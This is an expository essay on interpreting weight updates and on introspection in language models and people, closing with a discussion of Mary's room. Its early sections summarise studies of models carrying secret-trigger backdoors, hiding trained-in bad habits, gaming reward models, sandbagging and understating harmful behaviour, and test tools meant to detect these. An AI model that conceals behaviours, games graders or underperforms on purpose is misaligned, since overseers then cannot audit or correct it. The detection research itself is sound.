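In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 updates, each of which trained a model to write about a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. One update, for example, made the model compare language models to basketball stars. They used 4,660 of the updates to train an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, that makes the altered model name its topic, and tested it on the other 100. With the adapter, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 when the altered model was asked without it. The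 score was almost as high when an invisible character replaced the code, although the adapter's training had included no such triggers.

A second adapter learned to summarize news. Each update came from 100 made-up stories about one event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and the adapter had to write a headline for the event. It scored 4.22. But neither this adapter nor the topic adapter worked on the other's updates.

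The adapters also failed to report the secret codes, getting 0 out of 100 right in each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to find out what a network has learned to do than which input triggers it. Similarly, a program might answer "yes" only to one password, and store that password in a scrambled form that is easy to check a guess against but hard to reverse. Anyone who reads the program can see that it sometimes answers "yes", but not which password they would have to type.

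Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model and much more varied lessons, and their adapter worked on models it had not been trained on. One test used 56 models that had hidden bad habits and had been further trained not to disclose them. An AI agent using the adapter identified the habit within ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. In another test, a model had learned dozens of tricks for getting high grades from a reward model, a system that grades answers during training. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 tricks, up from 2, but it never stated their shared aim of getting high grades. Other models had learned to obey harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, they often reported that they obeyed harmful requests, but they never mentioned the cipher.

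It also reported many habits the models didn't have, usually ones from its own training. It described some form of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) in 33% of answers from two models that sandbagged and in 16% of answers from comparable models that did not. If one model in ten sandbagged and these rates held, only about 19% of the answers that reported sandbagging would come from a model that sandbagged.

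These adapters may not read weights at all. They are attached to the altered model, so the answer may come from the model's own activations. Goel and colleagues leave this question open. Shenoy and colleagues found that, on a smaller model, an adapter limited to a single layer did 69% as well as the full one. They conclude that the adapter mostly brings out information the model could already access.

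### The Imprint Reader

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, set a harder task, which was to recover single facts as well as habits, with no clue about what kind of thing to look for. Their method has four steps:

1. They train a temporary copy of the model Qwen3-14B on eight questions and answers that all express one fact or one behaviour. The change in its weights is the update.
2. They add the update to the weights of the reader, which began as another copy of Qwen3-14B, so each number in the update has a matching weight in the reader.
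3. They ask the reader to describe what changed. The wording comes from a pool of 224 requests and has no connection with the lesson. A request might be to summarize the change in knowledge that the reader has just undergone.
4. They adjust the reader's own weights to make the correct description more likely. The update itself stays fixed, and they take it out again afterwards.

The quantity they reduce in the last step is

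loss = −log p(description | request, reader's weights + update)

They trained the reader on 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours. The facts came from collections of difficult questions, many of them scientific. The team kept a fact only if the model couldn't answer the question before the lesson and could afterwards, and a behaviour only if the model had learned it. This rules out failed lessons as a cause of failed readings. A quarter of the training cases were controls, half with an empty update and half with random noise. The correct response to these was that there was nothing to report.

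In the test, the reader made 100 attempts at each of 100 new facts and 100 new behaviours, and another language model judged the attempts. At least one attempt was right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours.

That is a very low rate for 100 attempts. If each attempt at a fact independently had a 1% chance of being right, at least one of the 100 would be right 63% of the time. For most facts, the reader's chance on a single attempt must have been far below 1%. A person who didn't already know the answer would also have no way to tell which of the 100 sentences to believe.

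The scores also need to be compared with how often 100 attempts would succeed with the wrong update in place, which the study doesn't report. Such successes would presumably be very rare for an obscure scientific fact. They could be more common for behaviours, because a reader that has seen thousands of habits might include a common one, such as checking intermediate results, among its 100 guesses.

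A separate test gives better evidence that the reader uses the update. Chen, Lin and Shao measured the probability the reader gave to the correct description of each lesson with no update, with the matching update, and with an update from a different lesson of the same type. They scored this in nats per token, where a gain of x nats multiplies a probability by e^x. The matching update improved the score by 0.2227 over no update, which makes each token about 25% more probable on average. The update from a different lesson improved it by 0.0972, or about 10%. So over two fifths of the benefit came from having any real update, perhaps because it signals that the answer should be a fact or a behaviour. The remaining 0.1255 depends on having the right update.

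Over a 20-token description, 0.1255 nats per token adds up to 2.5 nats, or about 3.6 bits, of information about the particular lesson. Specifying Ada Holm's invented birth date would take 15 bits. The 2.5 nats make the whole description about 12 times more probable, but it may still be so improbable that the reader never produces it. This is how there can be a clear gap even though the success rate is only 2%.

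The gap also doesn't show how detailed the information is. The swapped updates came from unrelated lessons, so a reader that could only tell chemistry from history would pass the test. A stricter test would swap updates that differ in one detail, such as whether the keys are in the refrigerator or the drawer. The 0.1255 figure is an average over both facts and behaviours, so it could come mostly from the behaviours.

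### Why behaviours may be easier to read than facts

Chen, Lin and Shao don't explain the difference between 2% and 16%. Strict marking may account for some of it. A description of a fact had to include the subject, the relation, the value and any necessary qualification, and it failed if a single number or name was wrong. A habit can be paraphrased more loosely and still be described correctly.

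A deeper reason may be how facts are stored. A ROME edit changes a block's output only to the extent that the input overlaps with the key for the edited subject. If ordinary training on a fact does something similar, the update has almost no effect until the subject comes up, and the request to the reader is deliberately worded to leave the subject out. A habit such as answering cautiously applies to many prompts, possibly including the request itself, so it can affect the reader's activations straight away.

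The news experiment fits this explanation. The adapter read those updates well, even though they also taught a model about an event. Every story in that training answered the same general prompt, "Please generate a short news story," so the model learned to write about the boat race whenever anyone asked for a story, which is as much a habit as a fact. The failure to recover secret codes fits too, because a code, like the subject of a fact, has to appear in the input before the change shows. A direct test would be to name the subject in the request and see whether the success rate for facts rises sharply. The name would give away part of the answer, but not what the model had learned about the subject.

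### Reading or guessing

A reader can also succeed by recognizing a familiar situation. Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights that the network had learned to play Breakout. Ahmed (2026) then tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. The networks had about 125,000 weights each and had learned to classify small images. Claude saw the weights as plain text and had no tools or class names.

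Claude correctly identified two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. It had noticed that the weights into the ten outputs fall into a group of four and a group of six. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one network, which doesn't affect how well it works. Claude found the group of four in its new place, but still named the outputs in the standard CIFAR-10 order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, and mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses.

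Claude did worse with less famous images. One network classified satellite pictures with 99.6% accuracy, but Claude said it was probably classifying photographs of animals. Claude labeled one output "frog" because it responded to a dark green feature, when the correct label was trees.

Claude did use the weights. It worked out from them that one network had stopped after about three training steps, and it distinguished networks trained on grey handwritten characters from those trained on colour photographs, although the prompts had the same wording. Ahmed concludes that Claude's local arithmetic near the network's input and output was sound, but that it guessed the meaning from familiar datasets. The conclusion is tentative, because Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for anyone. The audit also tested a general-purpose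 model on whole networks, rather than a trained reader on weight updates. But a trained reader can also guess, and the false reports from Shenoy and colleagues' adapter look like guesses of this kind.

### What a sound test needs

A method for putting a model's updates into words has to be tested on types of update it was not trained on. Goel and colleagues' adapters did very well on unseen updates of the type they had trained on but failed on the other type, so a high score on new examples of a familiar type is little evidence that a method would work on the changes made by ordinary training.

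The request must not hint at what the model learned. "What topic were you trained on?" reveals that there is a topic. The test setup can also give hints. Ten outputs and small square images suggested CIFAR-10 before Claude had read any weights. If every test model has a bad habit, a reader can do well by always suspecting one.

Training also has to reward a reader for outputting "nothing found" when that is true. Chen, Lin and Shao included such a reward, but their reader quickly learned to handle the empty and random updates, probably because these are easy to recognize. They report how well it did on these cases during training, but not how often it invented a lesson in new ones. A more demanding control would be an update from real training on text the model already knew well, because it would look like any other update but contain almost nothing new.

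Finally, researchers should check whether the description predicts what the model does. The readers' scores come mostly from comparing their descriptions with what the experimenters meant to teach, which can be the wrong standard. The models taught about joy and vermilion also began to call sand and skin vermilion. A judge who knew only the intended lesson would count a reader's report of this real change as an invention. Researchers could instead give the description to somebody who has never used the model and ask them to predict its answers to a hundred new questions, including some that the lesson shouldn't affect. If their predictions were no better than those of a person without the description, the description would be useless, even if it matched the lesson well.

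### What a correct sentence leaves out

Suppose a reader passed all of these tests and produced the statement that the model had learned that the keys are in the refrigerator. That would describe what the model learned using only the physical change, which nobody has done with a brain. The description still wouldn't explain how the weight change makes the model answer "refrigerator", or predict what would happen if someone reversed half of that change. The reader must contain some connection between weights and meaning to work, but that connection is itself spread over 14 billion weights.

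Researchers can use parts of the reader's link between words and weights without understanding it. Chen, Lin and Shao wrote a first-person statement that the reader had learned to refuse dangerous requests, and calculated which of the reader's weights most influenced the probability of that statement. They used this to choose 0.5% of the rows of weights in the original Qwen3-14B and set them to zero. The model's refusals of harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. With a statement of the opposite, they fell to 55.4%. The same calculation on an untrained copy didn't distinguish between raising and lowering refusals. The effects are small, but they suggest that the reader's link between words and weights is related to how the model works.

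Comparing individual neurons comes closer to an explanation that people could follow. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a model before and after further training. They found that the training reused functions the neurons already had, and they could find the neurons behind a hidden behaviour. An explanation of this kind might be that a neuron that used to respond to kitchens now also responds to keys, and makes "refrigerator" more likely. Anyone could test it by changing that neuron back.

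Even if every part of a network had been named, the connections between the parts would be hard to interpret. If three features share two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, anything that reads the "milk" direction also receives −0.5 times whatever the network writes for "keys". This looks like a connection between keys and milk, but it may only be a side effect of fitting three features into two dimensions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights. They can be large even between features that never occur together, so a reader can't tell from the size of a weight whether it matters. The team studied them in a one-layer transformer, where they could measure how much each connection changed the output and whether the change helped.

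Work on larger models has moved towards questions that can be answered without a complete account of the model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and now puts more of its effort into research it expects to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's investigations of misbehaviour often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a good description of the content of the model's activations may be enough to show this.

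## Whether a learner can report what changed in itself

Chen and colleagues built their weight-update reader partly because, in their view, language models can't perceive their own learning the way people do. People are less good at it than the comparison suggests. Someone who has just found the car keys in the refrigerator could report on the change in four ways:

- "I know that the keys are in the refrigerator."
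- "I learned it recently."
- "Learning it changed some of my other views, such as that I'd left them in my coat."
- "This is how my brain stores it."

A learner who can make one of these reports may be unable to make the next. For example, almost nobody who knows that Paris is the capital of France remembers learning it. To say which other views changed, a learner needs some record of the old ones, and remembering when the lesson took place isn't enough. The last report is a linking description of oneself, and people who can make the other three don't know which of their synapses changed.

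### Knowing when one learned something

A language model's activations can contain information about when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with meaningless aliases, divided the aliases into six groups and trained a small Llama model on facts about each group in turn. They gave the model a new question about each alias and averaged its activations for each group. Along one direction in activation space, the six averages lay in the order of training. A probe could distinguish the first group from the last more than 90% of the time, even for aliases that were new to the probe.

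The trace depends on more than how recently the model trained on a group. Training again on an early group moved that group to the recent end, but training on one group for three times as long also moved it in that direction. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, every group was equally recent, yet the probe still got about 63% right, where guessing would give 50%. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain the trace by the size of the activations or by the model's confidence, and they don't know exactly what it measures.

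The model could put this trace into words after further training. The researchers took a model that had learned two groups in turn and trained it to name the stage an alias came from. It was right for about 80% of the aliases left out of that training. Nobody knows whether a model could do this without such training. A model can therefore carry usable information about when it learned a fact without any sign that it can report the date.

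### Remembering an opinion after changing it

People often misremember what they used to think. In 1970, Bem and McConnell had students write essays against an opinion they had reported earlier. Students whose opinions shifted tended to remember having held the new opinion all along. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes a similar experiment from 1973. High-school students gave their views on busing pupils to integrate schools, then discussed the subject in groups where everyone agreed except one person, who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued for the other side. The students' views moved towards that person's, and they remembered their original views as closer to their new ones than they had been.

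Wolfe and Williams tested whether the same thing happens when people change a factual belief by reading. They asked students to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They picked 128 students with clear views, 72 who believed it and 56 who did not. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read an article of about 1,900 words that argued for one side, then rated their belief again and tried to recall their first rating.

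Students who read an article opposing their view were more likely to change that view, and they tended to remember their first rating as closer to the new one than it was. A student who went from 8 to 4 might remember having said 6. How well students understood the article made no difference to this bias. They knew they had just read about spanking and could answer questions about it, so they could have reported that they had recently learned something, but they were much less able to say how it had changed their opinion.

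The two-month gap weakens the result. Few people would remember a number they had ticked that long ago, and someone who has forgotten it can reasonably estimate it from their present opinion, because most opinions don't change much. The study therefore shows that people remember their old beliefs poorly, but they may still have noticed the change as it happened. Wolfe and Williams also chose a subject on which they didn't expect students to hold firm views. Someone who had acted on a belief, for example by searching a coat for their keys, would probably remember having held it.

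Wolfe and Williams point out that people can correctly say whether they have changed their minds only if they remember their old view accurately. In earlier studies that asked people this, the answers did not consistently match the measured change.

Daryl Bem explained such errors by proposing that people often infer their own attitudes from what they do, as an observer would. Dissonance theory instead holds that acting against one's opinion is uncomfortable and that people change the opinion to relieve the discomfort. Greenwald (1975) describes how the two theories differ on what happens when people are reminded of their original view. Dissonance theory predicts that their attitudes will change more, because the reminder makes the conflict more obvious. Bem's theory predicts that their attitudes will change less, because people infer them from behavior only when they have no clear inner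 evidence. The faulty memories are compatible with both theories.

### Reasons and rules that people can't state

People can also be wrong about why they did something a moment ago. The best-known evidence comes from a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and when asked whether position had mattered, nearly all said no. People who only heard about such situations often guessed the same reasons that participants gave, so Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on shared ideas about why people do things.

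Critics, including the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, reply that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced their choice. If they looked from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse, position affected only the order in which they looked, not their reasoning. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026), a review of 108 more recent studies, supports a milder conclusion than Nisbett and Wilson's. People are rarely completely unaware of how they reach decisions, but their understanding can be incomplete or wrong.

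Sometimes a person clearly has knowledge they can't state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognizing a face without being able to say how. In experiments that Arthur Reber began in the 1960s, people memorized strings of letters that followed a complicated set of rules, then sorted new strings by whether they followed the same rules. People in such experiments typically get 60 to 70% right, compared with 50% for guessing, even though they can't state the rules.

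These people may not have learned the rules at all. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau showed in 1990 that someone who knows only which pairs of letters tend to occur together can do about as well, and people can report many such pairs. If the participants learned these simpler patterns instead, they couldn't state the rules because they didn't know them, and the experimenters were asking them to report the wrong thing.

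A learner may be able to report some implicit knowledge, but only with extra work. In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington count knowledge as implicit if a person either can't express it in language or can do so only with a lot of extra processing. For example, a typist who can't say which letter is to the right of G may find out by imagining that they are typing. The typist has the information but can report it only by using the skill and observing the result.

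### Access, inference or a good guess

The typist, the shoppers and the students with faulty memories suggest three explanations for a correct self-report. The learner may have access to the inner state, so that the state causes the report. The learner may infer the answer from its own behaviour, as an observer could. Or it may guess from general knowledge about people or language models. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" only because it was trained to say so.

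An experimenter can test whether a learner has access to its inner state by changing that state and checking whether the learner's report changes with it. The experimenter has to keep the learner from seeing its own relevant behaviour, so that it can't infer the change from that. To rule out guessing, the experimenter also has to show that someone without access to that learner does worse on the same question.

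Researchers disagree about whether inference should count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept as a minimal case of introspection a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. They reject a model's account of how it wrote something creative. Other researchers count a self-report as introspection only if it draws on access that an outsider doesn't have.

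### Models that describe their own habits

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as choosing the riskier of two options, without any text that described it. When asked about themselves, the models said that they liked risk. They could not have copied this description from the training text, but the mechanism could still be very simple. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced such self-descriptions with an update of the same simple form as a ROME edit. Adding one fixed vector to the model's activations reproduced nearly all of the effect. Perhaps such a vector makes the model more likely both to choose a risky option and to use the word "bold" when describing itself. The report would then depend on the inner state, even though the model had not examined anything.

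Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, chose habits that nobody could guess. They gave each of 100 characters random preferences about five properties of some product. Each option's score is the sum, over its properties, of

preference weight × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose a simplified character cares about two properties of a washing machine, with a weight of −100 for noise and −40 for price. A machine 80% of the way up the noise range and 10% up the price range scores −80 − 4 = −84. A quieter, more expensive machine at 30% and 90% scores −30 − 36 = −66, so the character prefers the second machine. The researchers trained models only to make such choices and, in separate conversations, asked them to state the weights.

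After 1,000 training steps, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences. The preference weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those its choices revealed. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. So the model could use what it had learned before it could describe it accurately. The preference weights were random, so the model couldn't have guessed them from general knowledge, and it couldn't see its earlier choices when it reported the weights.

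The location of the change seems to matter. In the model that reported accurately, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier. A smaller model that reported badly after ordinary training did much better when training changed only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores it early enough for later layers to put it into words. They also found that accurate models used more of the same parts of the update for choosing and for reporting, which is evidence that the changes behind their choices also caused their reports. But the scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlapped, so this test can't establish whether a particular model's reports are trustworthy.

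Guessing predicts a model's ordinary behaviour as well as the model's self-knowledge does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the predictions with what each model did in nine sets of tests. The table gives the average correlations.

| What the predictor saw | The model, about itself | The same model, about AI in general | Other models, about themselves |
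|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did. Nisbett and Wilson made the same kind of comparison with outsiders. The one reliable effect of asking models about themselves was that they understated harmful behaviour. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the model partly described how it behaved before the training.

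*Looking Inward* (2024), by contrast, reports that a model can learn to predict its own answers better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. It defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that don't follow from one's training data. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also concludes that leading models have privileged access to how they will behave, though success doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks. *Looking Inward* may be compatible with Blandfort and Pawar, since a model could predict a short answer by partly working it out, like the typist. That would help much less with a long conversation, and the models in *Looking Inward* did predict long outputs poorly.

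### Concepts placed in a model's activations

Lindsey tested a model's access to its own states more directly by changing its activations and asking whether it noticed. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey told the model that somebody might inject a thought, then added the vector in some trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed one.

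In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if Claude had said it. Claude normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into Claude's earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intentional. This report depended on Claude's inner state but was still false, since Claude had not chosen the word.

Models notice injected concepts more reliably than they can name them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B noticed up to 54% of injections but named at most 14% correctly. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". They compare this pattern of real detection followed by a made-up explanation to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar division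 inside another model. In layers soon after an injection, some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that favour answering "No". The model names the concept using largely different parts, in later layers.

A model's denial isn't good evidence that it has registered nothing. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found clear signs of detection inside a model that denied any injection. When they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it correctly reported injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false reports.

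It is less clear that the models detect changes to their activations specifically. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported these as injections too. They still couldn't tell the two kinds of manipulation apart when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, so they may only notice that something is odd. Singh and colleagues also argue that even perfect detection would not settle whether models introspect, because a simple mechanism that responds when activations get too large could detect the changes without representing anything about the model's own thoughts.

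Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked models which of nine sentences an experimenter had altered inside the network. Early in one model's training, a probe could find the altered sentence 98% of the time, while the model was right 11% of the time, which is chance. By the end of the base model's training, the model was right 90% of the time. Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37% of the time. The alteration leaves a trace that spreads through the network without any special ability to look inward, so a model that learns to report the trace may have no wider access to its own workings.

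### Reporting a change in the weights

Injecting a concept disturbs a network that otherwise works as before, whereas ordinary learning changes the network itself and overwrites the old weights. A model that has come to believe the keys are in the refrigerator can't compare itself with its earlier version unless the earlier belief left a trace. The students who misremembered their earlier views on spanking had much the same problem.

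One could test for such a trace by teaching one copy of a model that the keys are in the coat and another that they are in the drawer, then training both until they gave the same answers, placing the keys in the refrigerator. Each copy would then be asked what it used to believe. Both would make the same guess from general knowledge, and their current answers about the keys wouldn't reveal which belief each had held. If each copy named its own former belief, some record of it must have survived in its weights.

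A similar test could check whether a model can report where it stores a fact. An experimenter could freeze layers, as Atkinson and colleagues did, to put the same fact into the early layers of one copy of the model and the later layers of another. If the copies behaved alike, neither could infer the answer from its own behavior. A model would probably need training on many such pairs before it could answer, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model needed training to report when it had learned an alias. Even a correct answer, such as "in the early layers", would give a location without a linking description.

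## Mary's room and the claim that some learning cannot be put into words

A person can learn where the car keys are just by being told they are in the refrigerator. Some learning doesn't seem to work this way. Someone who has never seen red can be told which wavelengths cause it, that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to green, and apparently still not know what it looks like. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson used this difference to argue that not all facts are physical.

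### Jackson's argument

Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, watching lectures on a black-and-white television. She has learned everything that physics, chemistry and neuroscience could ever reveal about colour vision, including how light from a clear sky leads a person to say "The sky is blue." One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argues as follows:

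1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about human colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she gains some information about colour vision that she didn't have before.
3. So some information is not physical.

If he is right, physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false.

The underlying idea goes back at least to 1925, when the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel who could work out the exact structure of ammonia but couldn't predict its smell. Mary also has a partial real-life parallel in Knut Nordby, a psychologist who specialized in colour vision and saw no colours at all.

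The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* explains that Jackson's word "information" can mean either knowledge or facts. If Mary only lacked some knowledge, physicalism could still be true. Her case threatens it only if there was a fact she didn't know. Suppose, for example, John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten who he is and thinks he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realizes that he himself is there, he gains knowledge, but many philosophers would say he learns no new fact.

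### Would she learn anything?

Daniel Dennett rejects the second premise. He thinks people imagine Mary knowing a great deal and fail to appreciate what knowing everything would mean. If someone tried to trick her by making a blue banana the first coloured thing she saw, she could examine her own brain with a scanner. Because she knows how a normal brain responds to blue and to yellow, she could tell that the banana was the wrong colour.

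This shows that Mary could name the colour, but not that she knew beforehand how it would look. If she has to see the banana and then work out that this must be blue, she has just learned what blue looks like. Dennett needs the stronger claim that she could have imagined blue correctly while in the room. *Seeing Red*, a 2011 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that nobody expects people who have studied colour vision more to care much less about seeing a colour for the first time. Dennett can reply that no real person comes close to knowing everything, but that makes his claim hard to test.

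Other physicalists question the first premise. Lectures can convey how physical things are arranged and what they do, but perhaps not what they are like in themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* notes that this reply may not help physicalists much. It arguably makes consciousness, or something close to it, a basic feature of the universe, which is roughly what supporters of Jackson's argument wanted to show.

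### An ability, a representation or an old fact

Most physicalists accept that Mary gains something but deny that it is a new fact about the world. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow hold that she gains the abilities to recognize, remember and imagine red. On their view, lectures could not have given her these abilities, just as they cannot teach someone to ride a bicycle, and this does not imply that either involves anything non-physical.

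Defenders of Jackson's argument answer that Mary can reason with her new knowledge as she could with a truth. She can infer that if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that, and an ability can't be the "if" part of an inference. Crane, in *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge*, adds that a person can gain an ability and learn a fact at the same time. Lewis and Nemirow therefore have to show that Mary gains only abilities.

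The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separates two steps in Mary's learning by imagining a character called Marianna, who moves from a black-and-white room to a place with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no bananas or pictures of the sky. Marianna can now recognize, remember and imagine several colours, but she doesn't know which of them other people see when they look at the sky, and she might guess that it is the colour of the chairs. She finds out when she goes outside. The first step may only give her an ability, but the second certainly looks like learning a fact. Mary takes both steps at once, which may be part of why it seems so obvious that she learns a fact.

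Paul Churchland thinks that Mary gains a different kind of representation, which is not made up of sentences and doesn't fit everyday categories of knowledge. Similarly, someone could memorize every weight of an artificial network trained to recognize faces and be no better at recognizing them. The memorized list has the same numbers as the network, but only the network responds to a face. A difference in representation would explain why lectures leave something out, without adding anything non-physical. But like Lewis and Nemirow, Churchland has to show that Mary doesn't also learn a fact.

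Physicalists most often reply that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. Astronomers who discovered that the evening star is the morning star learned something important, but they didn't discover another planet. In the same way, Mary already knew about the brain state involved in seeing red, and now she also knows it from being in it. Crane accepts all of Jackson's premises, and even the conclusion that not all facts are physical facts, provided that "fact" means a truth that someone can know. On this reading, the argument shows that people can know some truths only if they have had certain experiences, but not that those experiences are non-physical.

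The comparison with Venus makes this reply look easier than it is. People could know Venus in two ways because it has two features, shining after sunset and shining before dawn. If Mary can know a brain state in two ways because it has two features, the second may be the non-physical one that Jackson was looking for. David Chalmers worries similarly that any concept rich enough to explain what Mary learns may bring in something non-physical. John doesn't need an extra feature to think of himself as "I", so his case avoids this difficulty. But somebody could end John's confusion by telling him who he is, while nothing anyone could tell Mary in her room seems to give her what she lacks.

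### Jackson's change of mind

Physicalists can also say that seeing red is a brain process in the way that water is H₂O, an identity nobody could have discovered by reasoning alone. Jackson replied that we cannot deduce that water covers most of the planet just from the fact that H₂O does, but we can if we add that H₂O is the clear, almost tasteless stuff that fills lakes and oceans. A complete physical story would include all such details, so if physicalism were true, Mary should be able to deduce everything about colour vision without leaving her room.

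In the late 1990s, Jackson became a physicalist. He still thought that the complete physical truth would allow someone to deduce everything else, so he had to deny that Mary learns a new truth. He now holds that having an experience is just representing the world as being a certain way. In his view, the special property that seeing red seems to reveal does not exist, but experience can still represent it, just as people can believe in fairies. He agrees with Lewis and Nemirow that what Mary gains is an ability.

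Crane objects that the argument would work equally well for taste, smell or pain, so Jackson would have to treat all of these as illusions too. Crane finds it "barely credible" that pain is an illusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions why Jackson's new view leads him to say that Mary gains abilities, when he could have said that she learns nothing.

### Martha

The LessWrong series that begins with *Seeing Red* asks a different question: what would make a mind report that it had learned something it couldn't express? It describes an imaginary creature called Martha, whose mind has three relevant features:

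- It is a network of concepts, memories, emotions and actions. The connections between them vary in strength and change as she learns.
- A small part of the network connects to language, and Martha can talk only about what happens there. Most of the work of seeing goes on elsewhere.
- A separate process detects learning. When the language part rearranges on a large scale, this process traces the changes back to the new concept or link that started them and produces the thought "I just learned X."

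The process works well when Martha hears a story in which the villain turns out to be the hero's father. Her concepts of the two men merge, and much else changes as a result. She realizes that the hero's old teacher must have lied, and that it would no longer be a happy ending if the hero killed the villain. The process traces these changes back to the merged concepts, which are in the language part, so Martha can say what she has learned.

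Now suppose that Martha, like Mary, has never seen colours but knows all the colour words and has an excellent understanding of her own brain. When her colour vision starts to work, the following happens:

1. A huge number of new connections form in the visual parts of her network, outside the language part.
2. They affect how strongly her colour concepts are tied together, so the language part rearranges as well.
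3. The process detects a large change and traces it to what she knows about colours.
4. It searches the language part for a new link, perhaps between "apple" and "red". But she has known for years that apples are red, and the links that are new lie outside the area it searches.
5. Martha reports that she has learned something about colours but can't say what it is.

Mary could have predicted all of this, including her own report, but it would still have happened, because knowing which connections will change doesn't change them. Similarly, a language model with a full list of weight changes in its prompt still has its old weights.

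The model also fits the kinds of experience that people find hard to express, which are conscious but depend mostly on unconscious processing, such as tasting pineapple for the first time. Digesting the pineapple is not such an experience because people are normally unaware of it, and counting 113 sheep for the first time is not one because counting is conscious throughout. However, studies of tacit knowledge suggest that recognizing a face also depends on processing that people can't describe, and few philosophers conclude from this that face recognition isn't physical.

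Martha weakens the main reason for accepting the second premise of Jackson's argument, that Mary learns something. The reason is that the premise seems obvious, but if a physical process would make it seem obvious whether or not there was a non-physical truth to learn, then its seeming obvious is poor evidence for such a truth. The series goes further and says Martha shows that the argument is not logically valid, because a purely physical creature would react in the same way. This isn't quite right, because the argument starts from the claim that Mary learns something, not from what she says about it, and Martha's report might be false.

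Anyone who accepts Jackson's argument faces a related problem, which Chalmers calls the paradox of phenomenal judgment. If physical causes fully explain why people say consciousness is not physical, then consciousness itself appears to play no part in causing them to say it.

### Two objections to the model

One reader of the series objected that Martha would find something new to name. As her visual system began sorting colours, a concept for each main colour would form in the language part and merge with the colour word already there. She could then say confidently that she had learned what red looks like. This is close to what Mary says in *Seeing Red* when she first sees an apple.

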